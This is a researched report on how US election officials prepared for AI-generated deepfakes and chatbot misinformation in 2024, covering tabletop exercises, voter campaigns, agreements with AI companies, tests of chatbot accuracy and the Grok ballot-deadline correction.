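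In *Statement of Adrian Fontes*, his testimony to a congressional committee that September, Fontes (2024) said police officers needed separate training. They rarely deal with elections and try not to look political, so they may not know when to step in. The Cipher Brief (2024) reported in July that his office was planning sessions for police in the north, center and south of the state and had given departments a pocket guide to Arizona election law. Fontes also told the committee that his office had organized six regional exercises. It had held three by July, including the journalists' session, so the six may include the three police sessions.

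The scenarios also changed. *AI deepfakes a top concern for election officials with voting underway* (Dwyer and Herndon, 2024) describes a fictional case in which an AI-generated headline on Election Day reported shootings at polling places and said officials had moved the vote to the next day, November 6.

### What Arizona changed afterward

Some of the changes were personal. Constance Hargrove, elections director in Pima County, told her staff to walk to her office and ask whether she had sent any email that did not sound like her. Lewis removed some of her Facebook friends and began posting photos that showed only part of her face. Cropping new photos may not help much, because an elected official's speeches and interviews are already public.

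Fontes also set up an advisory committee on AI and election security. Its 13 outside members included people from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, and some who had helped build the December exercise. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) & Election Security Advisory Committee* (Fontes, 2025), a presentation to other secretaries of state, lists what followed. The office kept AI-made injects in its training for county officials, wrote a policy on AI note-taking, and worked with Arizona State University on a clinic and a "sandbox" where officials could try out AI tools. The committee's work turned out to be more about AI's potential than about "doom and gloom".

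Arizona's counties had better security by the summer of 2024, but the exercise may not be the reason. In *Switching from Defense to Offense*, Varvel and Tunnell (2024) reported that the state was offering counties website protection and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and that every county had moved to a .gov address. They attributed these changes to visits to every county, security assessments by state and federal bodies, and grants. Many of the measures would probably have gone ahead without the exercise.

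### The scenario planner

The exercise reached one state, and Larry Norden of the Brennan Center told the *Anchorage Daily News* that "there is no way we are going to work with all 50 states" before November. So the three groups that had helped Arizona published a guide on May 8, 2024, written by Norden, David Evan Harris and two others. An office could read it on its own or use it to run a drill.

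The guide divides AI attacks into those that mislead the public, trick election workers, or harass them. It works through nine scenarios, each with steps to take before and during the attack. In one, election workers receive a voicemail in which an official's cloned voice says that a court has ordered the polls to stay open an extra hour. The guide advises the office to set up a phone number before the election that polling place captains can call to confirm any unusual order. On the day, it advises staff to save the voicemail, alert their lawyer, the FBI, CISA and EI-ISAC, and announce the correct hours.

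In another scenario, AI callers tie up the office's phone lines. Each caller asks a reasonable question and gives a name from the voter rolls, so staff cannot just hang up. The guide recommends keeping internal phone lines separate from public ones so that election workers can still reach each other. For a flood of differently worded records requests, it recommends a CAPTCHA with provisions for people with disabilities. That would stop simple bots, but not a person who pastes in AI-written requests.

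Most of the advice is ordinary, such as practicing how to post a correction on every channel within 30 minutes, agreeing on a code word in person, and verifying a suspicious request through a different channel from the one it came in on. It also includes registering accounts on platforms an office doesn't plan to use, so that an impostor can't take the name. Because small offices could not do everything in six months, the Brennan Center for Justice also issued a checklist of the steps most achievable before November.

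### The Bipartisan Policy Center's five exercises

The Bipartisan Policy Center ran its exercises in Georgia in April 2024, Pennsylvania in May, Michigan in June, and North Carolina and Ohio in July. Jackson, Weil and Adler (2024) published the results that October in *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration*. The exercises were group discussions, with no budget to spend.

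Participants included local and state officials, technology company staff, emergency managers and members of the National Guard. The organizers did not publish participants' names, so that they could speak frankly. Participants formed four teams. One planned how election officials would respond, and another planned how journalists, technology companies and others outside government would respond. A "blue sky" team could imagine unlimited resources. A team of "disruptors" invented new problems, which the organizers introduced midway through the exercise.

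Jackson and colleagues sorted the scenarios into eight types of threat.

| Threat | Example | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Fake campaign messages | AI makes a politician appear to say something damaging | Leave it to journalists and platforms |
| False voting information | A copied election website lists the wrong polling places | Spread correct information through every available partner |
| False claims of misconduct | Altered body-camera footage shows workers mishandling ballots | Respond quickly and explain the real safeguards |
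| Rumors that exploit real errors | A misprogrammed scanner miscounts ballots | Investigate first, then disclose the mistake |
| Impersonation of officials | A fake order from the state changes ballot rules | Check it through normal channels and with colleagues |
| Spam and interference | AI-written complaints flood an office | Reply in batches and make mass submission harder |
| Security threats | AI-generated calls threaten election board members | Arrange police protection in advance |
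| Refusal to certify | A local board will not approve the results | Go to court, having briefed judges beforehand |

Participants quickly agreed that responding to fake campaign messages was not their job. Their job is to make sure people can vote, and an office that corrected a video about a candidate would look partisan. They did think they should correct false information about when, where and how to vote. The state deepfake laws mostly cover fakes of candidates rather than false voting information, and Colorado's sends complaints about such fakes to the chief election official.

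Officials also thought a faked order from the secretary of state was unlikely to fool them. States do not announce major changes by personal phone call, and the officials said they would check with colleagues in group chats. They worried more about someone impersonating a lesser-known local official in a call to temporary poll workers, who work a few days a year and may not know the usual channels.

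This confidence is reasonable for a fake change in ballot rules, since a real one would come with paperwork. It is less reassuring for a fake order to extend voting hours, because a real order can come late on Election Day and require immediate action. Arizona's exercise used a fake order of this kind. Its participants also heard the cloned voices, while officials at the Bipartisan Policy Center's exercises predicted how they would react to one.

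The report's main finding was that AI mostly made existing problems worse and created few new ones. Some of the most alarming scenarios needed no AI. In one, someone puts ballots covered in baking soda into drop boxes. The Postal Service tests mail for dangerous substances, but drop-box ballots never pass through the mail, so the count could stop until someone showed the powder was harmless. Workers would then have to copy the votes onto clean ballots, because powder-covered ones cannot go through the machines.

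Many of the other problems were about communication. Officials could not disprove a rumor that hackers had broken into a voting machine vendor. They might have to run the ballots again on a clean copy of the software and audit them by hand while the rumor kept spreading. One participant said that legal remedies exist for everything, but there are "many news cycles between an event and that solution".

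This finding is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem, because the organizers and participants invented the scenarios, and people who have worked through several elections tend to imagine worse versions of what they have already seen. CISA had made the same finding that January, and the report used CISA's list of AI risks as a source. The exercises are better evidence that officials already had usable plans for many of these problems.

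The exercises exposed gaps in preparation. In a scenario where rioters broke into a counting center, one official was surprised to learn that the office's scanners probably stored backup totals. Participants could not agree on how to respond to messages that discouraged voting but contained no false claims about the rules. They were also unsure whether they could make private vendors speak publicly after a suspected hack, though some suggested requiring it in contracts. Some proposed inviting judges and court clerks to future exercises, since the worst scenarios all ended in court.

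### Other states and CISA

Minnesota's secretary of state held a half-day security training in January 2024 with representatives from 50 of its 87 counties. The training covered cyberattacks and physical threats and included video scenes about deepfakes. In Michigan, Jocelyn Benson's office developed exercises similar to Arizona's for clerks, police and first responders, according to Democracy Docket's *AI's Impact on Elections*. North Carolina added scenarios about false information to drills that already covered hazards such as severe weather. Only a few counties took part, but the state sent the lessons to the rest.

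Other exercises focused on older threats. Star News' *Secretary hosts law enforcement tabletop on secure elections* reported that Georgia's secretary of state held an exercise on physical security for officials from more than seven counties. Montana's secretary of state worked with CISA on an exercise that brought together county election staff, police and emergency managers.

The largest exercise was Tabletop the Vote, a national event that CISA ran with NASS and NASED. The seventh annual edition took place online over four days in August 2024, with state and local officials from across the country and more than a dozen federal bodies. CISA's *Election Security Partners Host 7th Annual Tabletop the Vote Exercise for 2024* (2024) described planning for cyber and physical incidents and did not mention AI. AI may still have come up, since CISA staff had taken part in Arizona's exercise and,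 according to Moore, were sharing its ideas with other states.

Most states seem to have done less. In 2024, CNN asked election officials in all 50 states how they planned to combat deepfakes. CyberScoop reported that fewer than half of the 33 that replied, so at most 16, named a specific training, policy or program. Some of those may have had only a policy.

### What the organizers did not measure

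Published accounts of the exercises rely on what participants and organizers said. People called the Arizona event eye-opening, and one participant found the chaos easier to handle on the second day. That participant may have become better at handling an election crisis, or may only have learned how the game worked. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission gave the exercise a 2023 innovation award, but the citation describes the program and reports no results.

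Facilitators in Arizona wrote down each team's actions and purchases. Those notes could have shown how many teams obeyed the fake court order and how long the others took to check it, but neither the Brennan Center's guide nor Fontes's later presentations include such figures. The Bipartisan Policy Center did not score its teams either. There also appears to be no study of whether officials who attended did better in November 2024 than those who did not. Arizona did plan to evaluate another election program, which placed students in county offices.

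A simple test of the exercises would be to send a cloned voicemail, without warning, to counties that had taken part and counties that had not, and count how many called back to check. Offices already test their staff with fake phishing emails, and Arizona's slides recommended doing so. The test should also include some genuine urgent messages, because the suspicion that helps against an impostor could also delay the response to a real court order to keep the polls open. Lewis said that by the end of the exercise her attitude was "Trust no one", and Hargrove said she and her colleagues "began to question everything".

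Organizers could answer that spotting fakes was only one purpose. Arizona's slides also listed building relationships among the people who run elections, and Jackson and colleagues had the same goal. An official who has met the state's security staff knows whom to call in any emergency. Building these relationships is probably the strongest case for the exercises, and it does not depend on how realistic the fakes were. In a study that CyberScoop cited, Jon Bateman and Dean Jackson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that repetition or the authority of the source often affects whether people believe something more than realism does.

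Lewis said in May 2024 that the fake of her made for the December exercise matched her voice exactly but exaggerated some of her facial features, and that the technology had already improved since then. The guide published that month told officials to look for lips out of step with the words, odd shadows and robotic speech, but warned that no detection method was foolproof. Its advice to confirm a message through a second channel was safer, because that works however realistic the fake is.

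## Guidance to voters, 2023 to November 2024

Election offices trained their own staff to check suspicious messages through a second channel. They similarly advised voters to check claims about voting on the website of the secretary of state or county clerk before believing or sharing them. Many offices also listed flaws that might reveal a deepfake, though this advice soon became outdated. New Mexico spent about $350,000 on a campaign about deepfakes, while several other states relied on press releases, web pages and interviews.

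### The trusted-information campaign

Since November 2019, NASS has run a campaign that presents election officials as the people to ask about elections. It relaunched the campaign on November 28, 2023, under the hashtag #TrustedInfo2024 (NASS, 2023). Steve Simon of Minnesota, the association's president-elect, warned that AI would probably make false information more convincing and spread it faster. He asked voters to share only information from election offices and, "when in doubt", to contact his office or their local one.

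Republican-led offices also joined the campaign. Michael Watson of Mississippi signed up in January 2024, according to the Mississippi Secretary of State's *Secretary Michael Watson Joins National Association of Secretaries of State* (2024). Iowa's Paul Pate, who had helped start the campaign as NASS president in 2019, joined in February, according to the Iowa Secretary of State's *Avoid Mis- and Dis-Information, Turn to Secretary Pate and County Auditors*.

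The campaign was mostly a slogan and a set of links. NASS's *#TrustedInfo2024 Initiative* lists a week of themed events in September 2024, a video contest that Indiana won, and official question-and-answer pages for every state. It also links to CanIVote.org, where voters can find their own election official. Companies that sell voting equipment, including ES&S and Hart InterCivic, donated goods or promotional material. Accepting these donations was awkward for a campaign about trust, since voting machine companies had been at the center of false claims about the 2020 election.

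Few offices used the hashtag much in the 2022 election. Merivaki and Suttmann-Lea (2024), in *Combating Misinformation and Building Trust in Elections*, analyzed 50,000 social media posts by state and local election officials from September 10 to November 15, 2022. The hashtag appeared in about 8% of state officials' election posts and 2% of local officials' posts. Only about twenty state offices used it, and the counties that used it were mostly in other states. North Carolina did not use it and ran its own campaign, with a different theme for almost every day of the week, which county boards reposted.

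Many local offices could not have taken part, because they had no social media accounts. Merivaki and Suttmann-Lea found that 1,124 local offices, roughly one in eight, had a Facebook page in 2022, and only 76 were on Instagram. Brookings' *8 best practices for state election officials on AI* (2024) cited research that found that just 2% of counties were on Instagram or TikTok during the 2020 election, though more than 40% of young adults regularly got news from each of those platforms.

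The official pages also vary in quality, which limits how useful a campaign that sends everyone to them can be. *Do Voters Get the Information They Want?* (Rawte, Scott and colleagues, 2024) scored the questions and answers on all 50 states' election websites. The average was 0.41, with California at 0.70 and Georgia at 0.13, although Georgia's answers were among the easiest to read. The ranking is rough, because a quarter of the score depends on how positive the wording sounds, which does little for someone looking up a registration deadline.

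### New Mexico's deepfake campaign

New Mexico's secretary of state, Maggie Toulouse Oliver, ran a campaign devoted to AI, called "Seeing is no longer believing". Her office began work in November 2023, hired a local advertising agency and launched the advertisements on May 1, 2024, five weeks before the state's primary. They ran until November on television, radio, social media and billboards, and in newspapers, in English and Spanish. A website offered a quiz on spotting deepfakes and a one-page guide.

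The New Mexico Secretary of State's *How to Recognize A.I. Misinformation in 2024* (2024) lists signs of AI-generated video and audio. In video, they include flickering light, distorted edges around a face, skin that is too smooth or too wrinkled, and odd blinking. In audio, they include slurred words, a flat tone and background noise. The guide also gives advice that does not depend on spotting these flaws. Readers are advised to consider whether a message makes sense, such as one announcing a new voting date, check the secretary's website, avoid sharing anything doubtful and email the office about suspected deepfakes.

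At the secretaries' 2024 summer conference, Toulouse Oliver (2024) gave the campaign's budget as $315,000 in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, including $50,000 for the agency to develop it. Her office's later application for a NASS award, *Seeing is No Longer Believing* (New Mexico Secretary of State, 2025), reports a final commitment of about $350,000, with more than $276,000 going to advertising and materials.

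| Measure | By early summer 2024 | Whole campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Website users | 4,200 | More than 30,000 |
| Quizzes taken | 1,116 | 3,652 |
| Guides downloaded | 654 | 2,914 |
| Online ad views | Not given | More than 3.3 million |
| Billboard views | Not given | Almost 1.1 million |
| Television and radio ads aired | Not given | 430 and more than 1,300 |

The online ads and billboards averaged about two views per resident in a state of about 2.1 million people, though some people saw them many times and others never did. About one in eight website users took the quiz. The social media ads had a click-through rate of 3%, against a national average of 0.85%, which suggests that the subject interested voters.

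The office called the campaign a great success that had fostered confidence in elections. But its figures measure attention and do not show whether anyone became better at recognizing a fake or more likely to check a rumor with a county clerk. A short survey before and after the ads ran would have cost little compared with the advertising.

### Warnings from other states

Arizona's Adrian Fontes used a deepfake of himself to warn voters, and showed it on the television program *Meet the Press* in May 2024. In the video, the AI version says who it is imitating and that the real Fontes agreed to it. Graziosi (2024), in *Arizona official uses deepfake version of himself to warn voters*, thought the speech stilted but the footage fairly convincing. Fontes had reason to start with the basics, since only 41% of respondents in an Arizona poll that April knew anything about AI and elections, Democracy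 Docket reported.

His office also set up a system to alert voters and reporters to misleading AI material as soon as staff identified it, according to the NewDEAL Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Elections* (2024), a guide from a network of progressive state and local politicians. In *Protecting Arizona Voters From AI-generated Election Misinformation*, Arizona's attorney general advised people to compare a doubtful recording with officials' own accounts and to report election deepfakes to Fontes's office.

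Michigan Secretary of State Jocelyn Benson relied on people voters already knew. The NewDEAL Forum described her working with religious leaders and businesses to help voters find accurate information. In September 2024 she and a Microsoft manager briefed employers online, according to the Detroit Regional Chamber's *Navigating AI and Misinformation During the 2024 Elections* (2024). Advice from the session included being wary of anything that immediately provokes a strong emotion. Benson had told a Senate committee in March 2024 that she feared very local fakes, such as a text about long lines at one polling place or a post claiming that flooding had moved another. In her written evidence, *Testimony of Jocelyn Benson, Michigan Secretary of State* (2024), she also worried about convincing falsehoods in languages other than English.

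Michigan's web page on recognizing AI came from the attorney general, Dana Nessel, rather than from Benson. Her office's *AG Nessel Launches Website to Combat Election Misinformation from AI* (2024) is dated October 15, three weeks before Election Day. Vermont's secretary of state and attorney general had released a joint page and two videos the week before. Much of the Vermont Secretary of State's *A.I. Deepfakes & Scams* matches New Mexico's guide word for word. Reusing text is an inexpensive and sensible way for a small office to publish advice, but Vermont also copied the claims about blinking and skin texture, which were already becoming less useful.

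In an October article for voters, Mississippi's Watson wrote that he and most of the others at a cybersecurity training had struggled to tell real images from AI-made ones (Mississippi Secretary of State, 2024). He still called voters the final line of defense and asked them to learn "red flags" such as unusual lighting and awkward lip movements. If people at a training session on the subject could not see the difference, a voter glancing at a phone probably would not either. His other advice, to question sensational material and share only reputable content, was sounder.

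Governors, attorneys general or secretaries of state in at least ten states issued warnings that October, according to Pluribus News' *Officials issue warnings about AI-generated deepfakes ahead of Election Day*. The officials came from both parties. Kentucky's Republican secretary of state, Michael Adams, told legislators it was "too soon" to tell how AI would affect elections, but asked them to consider making it a crime to impersonate an election official, according to Horsley (2024), in *KY Secretary of State urges state lawmakers to protect election officials*.

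Pennsylvania used a federal election grant to run ads that explained the election itself. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Launches Digital Ad Campaign to Educate Voters* (2024) does not mention AI. The ads on election security ran on Facebook and Instagram from September 18 to November 16, continuing for 11 days after the vote, when claims about counting are most common. Other ads explained voting by mail and focused on older people, because election offices had rejected the mail ballots of voters aged 80 and over at more than twice the rate for those under 50. The state also put voting information on liquor store bags, in Meals on Wheels packages and in the recorded messages people hear while on hold about unemployment benefits. These channels reach people who do not follow an election office online.

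### The EAC's toolkit and other advice to offices

In August 2023, three months before NASS relaunched its campaign, the EAC published an AI toolkit that local offices could draw on to warn voters. It includes an overview of existing AI tools, an analysis of the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats of their uses in election work, tips on communicating about AI-generated content, and a handout that offices can adapt to direct voters to reliable information (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, 2023).

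The handout was probably the most useful part of the toolkit for an office with one employee, who could add a phone number and print it. The toolkit was general because the EAC wrote it for every state, and it treated AI as a possible help to offices as well as a danger. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Toolkits* page still offered it in 2026. The commission's newer guide, *AI in Action* (2026), covers how offices can use AI in their own work.

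In June 2024 the EAC and CISA released a guide to writing a public communications plan (Nextgov, *CISA, EAC release communications guide for state, local election offices*, 2024). CIS advised offices to establish themselves as a trusted source before trouble started, watch social media for false claims and report them. Brookings added that staff should choose carefully which false claims to answer, since a correction can draw attention to a rumor few people have seen. It also suggested that large counties share templates and talking points with small ones.

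### Marking real messages as genuine

An office can make its real messages easier to recognize instead of teaching people to recognize fakes. The simplest way is to use a .gov web address. In October 2024, days before ballots went out, Colorado Secretary of State Jena Griswold told voters why they could trust such an address and named the two official sites to use. Her office's *Secretary Jena Griswold Reminds Voters to Use Trusted Sources* (2024) also warned of deepfakes and suspicious calls, and told people not to share a claim if they could not find a second reliable source.

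Griswold's rule works only where election offices have .gov addresses, and in a 2024 count, only 31% of election office websites used .gov. Most voters who followed the rule in other states would therefore have had to doubt their own county's real website. They would also have had to doubt CanIVote.org, because NASS, which runs it, is an association rather than a government body.

A verified social media account is a weaker sign of authenticity. Since 2023, a blue check mark on X has mainly meant that someone pays for the account, while government accounts can get a gray one. Many voters don't know the difference, so an impostor can use a blue check mark to mislead them.

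An election office can sign a video by using a secret key to compute a code from the file, attaching the code to the video, and publishing a matching public key. Software can confirm that the file came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since. The States United Democracy Center's *Artificial Intelligence and the 2024 Election* suggested that officials consider such signatures for images and video. The NewDEAL Forum wanted a permanent "digital marker" on official communications but listed it among its longer-term ideas. The guidance from New Mexico, Vermont and Colorado did not ask voters to look for one. A missing signature does not show that a recording is fake unless offices sign nearly everything they publish, and a person who answers a robocall has no file to check.

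### Whether prebunking and warnings work

Prebunking means explaining a process, or warning of a false claim, before people encounter the claim. Pennsylvania's ads explained a process, while New Mexico's mainly warned of false claims. Experiments suggest that this difference matters.

*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports survey experiments in the United States and Brazil. Some participants were randomly assigned to read about the safeguards that protect elections, and others to read statements by people who rejected fraud claims that would have helped their own political side. Both kinds of message made people more confident in elections and less likely to believe in widespread fraud. In a further American experiment, the information about safeguards worked at least as well without an opening warning that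 others would try to mislead participants. The results for the second kind of message suggest why it mattered that Republican officials such as Pate and Watson joined the NASS campaign, because Republican voters were more likely to doubt the 2020 result.

Warnings that don't identify a particular false claim can also make people doubt true information. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton and colleagues (2020) showed about 3,000 Americans a mixture of true and false headlines. A general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in both the true and the false ones. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found a similar effect with video. In two online experiments, telling people about deepfakes did not help them pick out the manipulated videos, but made them more likely to think that whatever they watched was fake,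 including real footage.

"Seeing is no longer believing" is a warning of this kind, and a politician caught on a genuine recording would want voters to think much the same. The campaign's supporters could answer that it also told people where to check, which the participants in those experiments could not do during a survey. They could add that ignorance has its own dangers, as the Arizona poll suggested. But by the autumn of 2024, 57% of American adults were already extremely or very concerned about AI being used to influence the election, according to a Pew Research Center survey that Horsley cited. Another general warning had little to add for those voters, and an ad showing how their county tests its ballot scanners would probably have done more good.

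## Agreements with AI companies, and the Grok correction, 2024

In 2024, election offices urged voters to check claims about voting on official websites. Some voters asked chatbots instead, and an office could not change a chatbot's answers unless the company behind it cooperated. NASS made an informal arrangement with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. AI companies made a joint pledge in Munich that no election office signed. Election offices also bought software under ordinary contracts, which they could enforce in court.

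| Agreement | Who took part | What they promised | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASS and OpenAI, January 2024 | An association of state officials and one company | ChatGPT would send people with certain voting questions to CanIVote.org | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's accounts show |
| Munich accord, February 2024 | 20 technology companies at first, later 27 | Eight commitments on deceptive AI-made audio, video and images | Nobody |
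| Purchase contract | An election office and its supplier | Whatever the contract specifies | Either side, in court |

### A link to CanIVote.org

On January 15, 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it was working with NASS. ChatGPT would direct people who asked procedural questions, such as where to vote, to CanIVote.org, where they could find their own state's official voting information. OpenAI did not have to keep track of the rules in 50 states, and election officials kept control of the information voters found there.

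Makanju (2024), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described the arrangement as a partnership in a May 2024 letter to Senator Mark Warner. Neither account mentions a contract, an end date or a remedy if ChatGPT stopped sending people to the site. OpenAI also prohibited people who built products with its models from making chatbots that posed as a local government, or applications that misstated who could vote or when. OpenAI enforced those rules itself and could change them at any time.

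After the election, OpenAI reported that roughly 1 million ChatGPT responses had directed people to CanIVote.org in the month before the vote. On Election Day and the day after, about 2 million responses encouraged people who asked about results to check news sources such as the Associated Press.

The first figure counts responses, so one person may account for several. OpenAI did not report how many people followed the link or found what they needed there. It also gave no total for voting questions, so outsiders cannot calculate how often ChatGPT answered one without mentioning the site. Even if every response had gone to a different person, the link would have reached less than 1% of the more than 150 million people who voted. NASS could probably have measured part of the effect by counting visits to the site from ChatGPT.

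### Officials test the models, January 2024

Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, state and local election officials helped test how well AI models answered voters' questions. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the nonprofit news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, organized the session. According to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries*, the organizers invited about two dozen election officials from both parties, along with AI researchers, election scholars and journalists.

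The participants worked in small teams, and each team sent a question to five models at once: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. Team members checked each answer against official sources and voted on whether it was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased. Many of the questions came from election offices' own question-and-answer pages, and none was meant to trick the models. The analysis covered 26 questions and 130 answers.

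In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), a majority of raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful and 38% incomplete. No model correctly explained that Texas voters cannot wear a MAGA hat at the polls. Llama 2 described a way for Californians to vote by text message, which no state allows. When asked where to vote in a mostly Black North Philadelphia zip code, Gemini answered that no voting precinct had that code.

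Four of the five models wrongly told Nevada voters that registration closes weeks before the election, although the state has same-day registration. Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state, took part in the test and said the answers scared him, because someone who believed them close to Election Day would not have voted.

Karen Brinson Bell, who ran North Carolina's state elections board, had worried before the session about people using AI to invent falsehoods. The test made her realize that the models could also mislead voters who asked ordinary questions. This may be the harder problem for an office with a small staff, because the wrong answers appear in private conversations that the office never sees.

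GPT-4 was clearly the most accurate. When the teams asked where to vote in a particular zip code, it linked to official sources instead of listing polling places, which works well because polling places change between elections. But none of its answers mentioned CanIVote.org.

This does not show that OpenAI broke its promise, because it had promised the link only in ChatGPT, and the testers reached the models through the interface that companies provide for software developers. Meta called the whole analysis "meaningless" because the public would use its Meta AI chatbot rather than Llama 2. Proof News answered that developers build their own apps on these interfaces, so voters may use the models without knowing it. In February, Anthropic began showing some Claude users a pop-up that led to TurboVote, a voting information site run by the nonprofit Democracy Works, but like OpenAI's link, the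 pop-up did not appear in products that other companies built with the model.

The test was small and in English only, and the organizers did not claim that their questions were typical. It also had no comparison group, so it did not measure how often people get wrong answers from searching the web or asking a neighbor.

### The Munich accord

On February 16, 2024, technology companies announced a pledge at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported that executives from eight companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, presented it and that twelve others were signing, among them Elon Musk's X. The number of signatories later grew to 27. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*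 lists only companies and technology organizations, with no election offices or associations of officials.

The accord covers AI-made audio, video and images that deceptively fake a candidate or an election official, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. This scope matches what election offices feared more closely than that of most state deepfake laws, which mainly protect candidates. But the accord leaves out written text, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's written answer that gives the wrong registration deadline.

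The companies made eight commitments. They would develop technology to reduce the risks, assess their own models, try to detect deceptive content on their platforms and respond to it appropriately. They would also share what they learned with one another, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts and support public education.

The companies that signed the accord did not commit to banning or removing deepfakes. The Associated Press called the accord "largely symbolic" in KSL's *Tech companies sign accord to combat AI-generated election trickery*, and the Brennan Center for Justice called the pledges "entirely unenforceable". An official who believed a company had broken its pledge could complain publicly, but the accord gave nobody the power to investigate.

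Three months later, policymakers and researchers said they had seen too little concrete action, CyberScoop reported. Warner wrote to the companies in May to ask what they had done, and 85% of them gave him some information. The companies had another chance to report in September, on the accord's website. In December the Brennan Center asked all 27 companies for an account, and twelve replied.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated these reports. On average, the companies addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments each time. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, reported at every opportunity.

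The ratings are probably generous, because the researchers did not check the companies' claims and gave each company the best of its three marks on every commitment. Even so, the Brennan Center's (2025) company ratings show gaps. Adobe got no credit for assessing its models for election risks, because it did not mention doing so. Anthropic got credit for testing its models and publishing results, but reported nothing on public education. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but described no specific measures.

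Under the accord, companies disclosed information that no law required them to give. Google, for example, detailed its spending on media literacy and a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. But Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center later said in an interview that the accord's website seemed to be gone and that he knew of no recent reporting on the commitments (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*).

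### False ballot deadlines from Grok

President Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on July 21, 2024. Within hours, Grok, the chatbot on X, gave a false answer about whether the Democrats could still replace him. It listed nine states as past their ballot deadlines, although none were: Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington.

Only paying X subscribers could use Grok, and it came with a disclaimer telling them to verify its answers. But people copied the answer into posts on several platforms that reached millions of people, according to the letter to Musk that the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) released. A voter who believed it might have thought Kamala Harris could not legally appear on the ballot, and then taken her name there as evidence of cheating.

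Grok kept repeating the error until July 31. According to KARE 11, the secretaries of state complained that X had taken ten days to fix the error after learning of it. *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say* (Axios, 2024) reported that Steve Simon of Minnesota called the company's response a "shoulder shrug".

On August 5, Simon sent Musk the letter with four other chief election officials, Jocelyn Benson of Michigan, Maggie Toulouse Oliver of New Mexico, Al Schmidt of Pennsylvania and Steve Hobbs of Washington. Schmidt is a Republican and the other four are Democrats. They asked X to direct Grok users with questions about American elections to CanIVote.org, and pointed out that ChatGPT already did so. They also quoted Musk's 2022 statement that the platform should become "by far the most accurate source of information".

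The Republican secretaries of state in Alabama, Indiana, Ohio and Texas did not sign, although the false answer had named their states too. Ohio's Frank LaRose had said a year earlier that he preferred to correct false posts without contacting the platforms.

By August 26, Grok was putting a notice above its answers to election questions that told users to visit Vote.gov for accurate information. Fernando (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* that X did not respond to a request for comment. The five officials had asked for a different website, but they thanked the company and called both sites trustworthy.

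The federal government runs Vote.gov, and the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant* described the EAC and CISA as the site's partners. Unlike CanIVote.org, Vote.gov has a .gov address, but a change in federal policy could alter the site.

The officials had almost no legal leverage. Minnesota's deepfake law, for instance, covers recordings and images, and the state's law against misleading voters requires an intent to stop them from voting. Neither law applies to a chatbot's mistake about candidates' deadlines. X had signed the Munich accord, but the accord did not cover written answers. The letter to Musk cited no law and did not mention the accord.

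The officials could speak with authority on the facts because they ran the elections that Grok had described wrongly. They could also point to a competitor's example, and they had the attention of the press. Their letter cannot have caused the correction, which came five days before it, after officials had contacted the company. The letter probably did prompt the notice about Vote.gov, which appeared within three weeks, though X never explained its reasons. The company could have removed the notice the next day without breaking any agreement.

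The new line of text above Grok's written answers also did not apply to its image generator, and users were flooding X with fake pictures of Harris and Donald Trump.

### Purchase contracts

An election office has more power over a company it buys from. Private companies supply much of the software that offices use to manage voter records, check people in at the polls and count ballots. If a supplier breaks a contract, the office can withhold payment, cancel or sue.

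A contract can therefore include promises about AI that an office could never demand from X. For example, a county could require its supplier to give notice before adding an AI feature, keep voter records out of training data and correct errors within a set number of hours. But a county that buys one license for a standard product will usually have to accept the supplier's terms, so such clauses are more realistic when a state buys for all its counties.

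Contracts matter most when software affects who stays on the voter rolls. Columbia County, Georgia, agreed in late 2023 to use EagleAI, a program that checks voter registrations against other records and flags registrations that may be out of date. Activists who doubted the 2020 result had promoted the program as a way to challenge registrations in bulk. A flag can be wrong, for instance when two people share a name or when a student's mail goes to another address. A contract could require the supplier to report how often its flags are wrong, but the county still has to follow state and federal law before it removes anyone.

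### Chatbots' answers in 2026

About half of American adults used chatbots before the 2026 midterm elections, up from a third in 2024, according to a June Pew survey cited in the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026).

Researchers at the States United Democracy Center gathered nearly 1,000 answers to basic voting questions from users in six swing states. They tested the free version of ChatGPT and the AI tool in Google Search, CyberScoop reported. The answers improved between 2025 and 2026, but the tools still directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time (States United Democracy Center, 2026). In a Forum AI study, nearly 36% of answers to election questions from four leading chatbots contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

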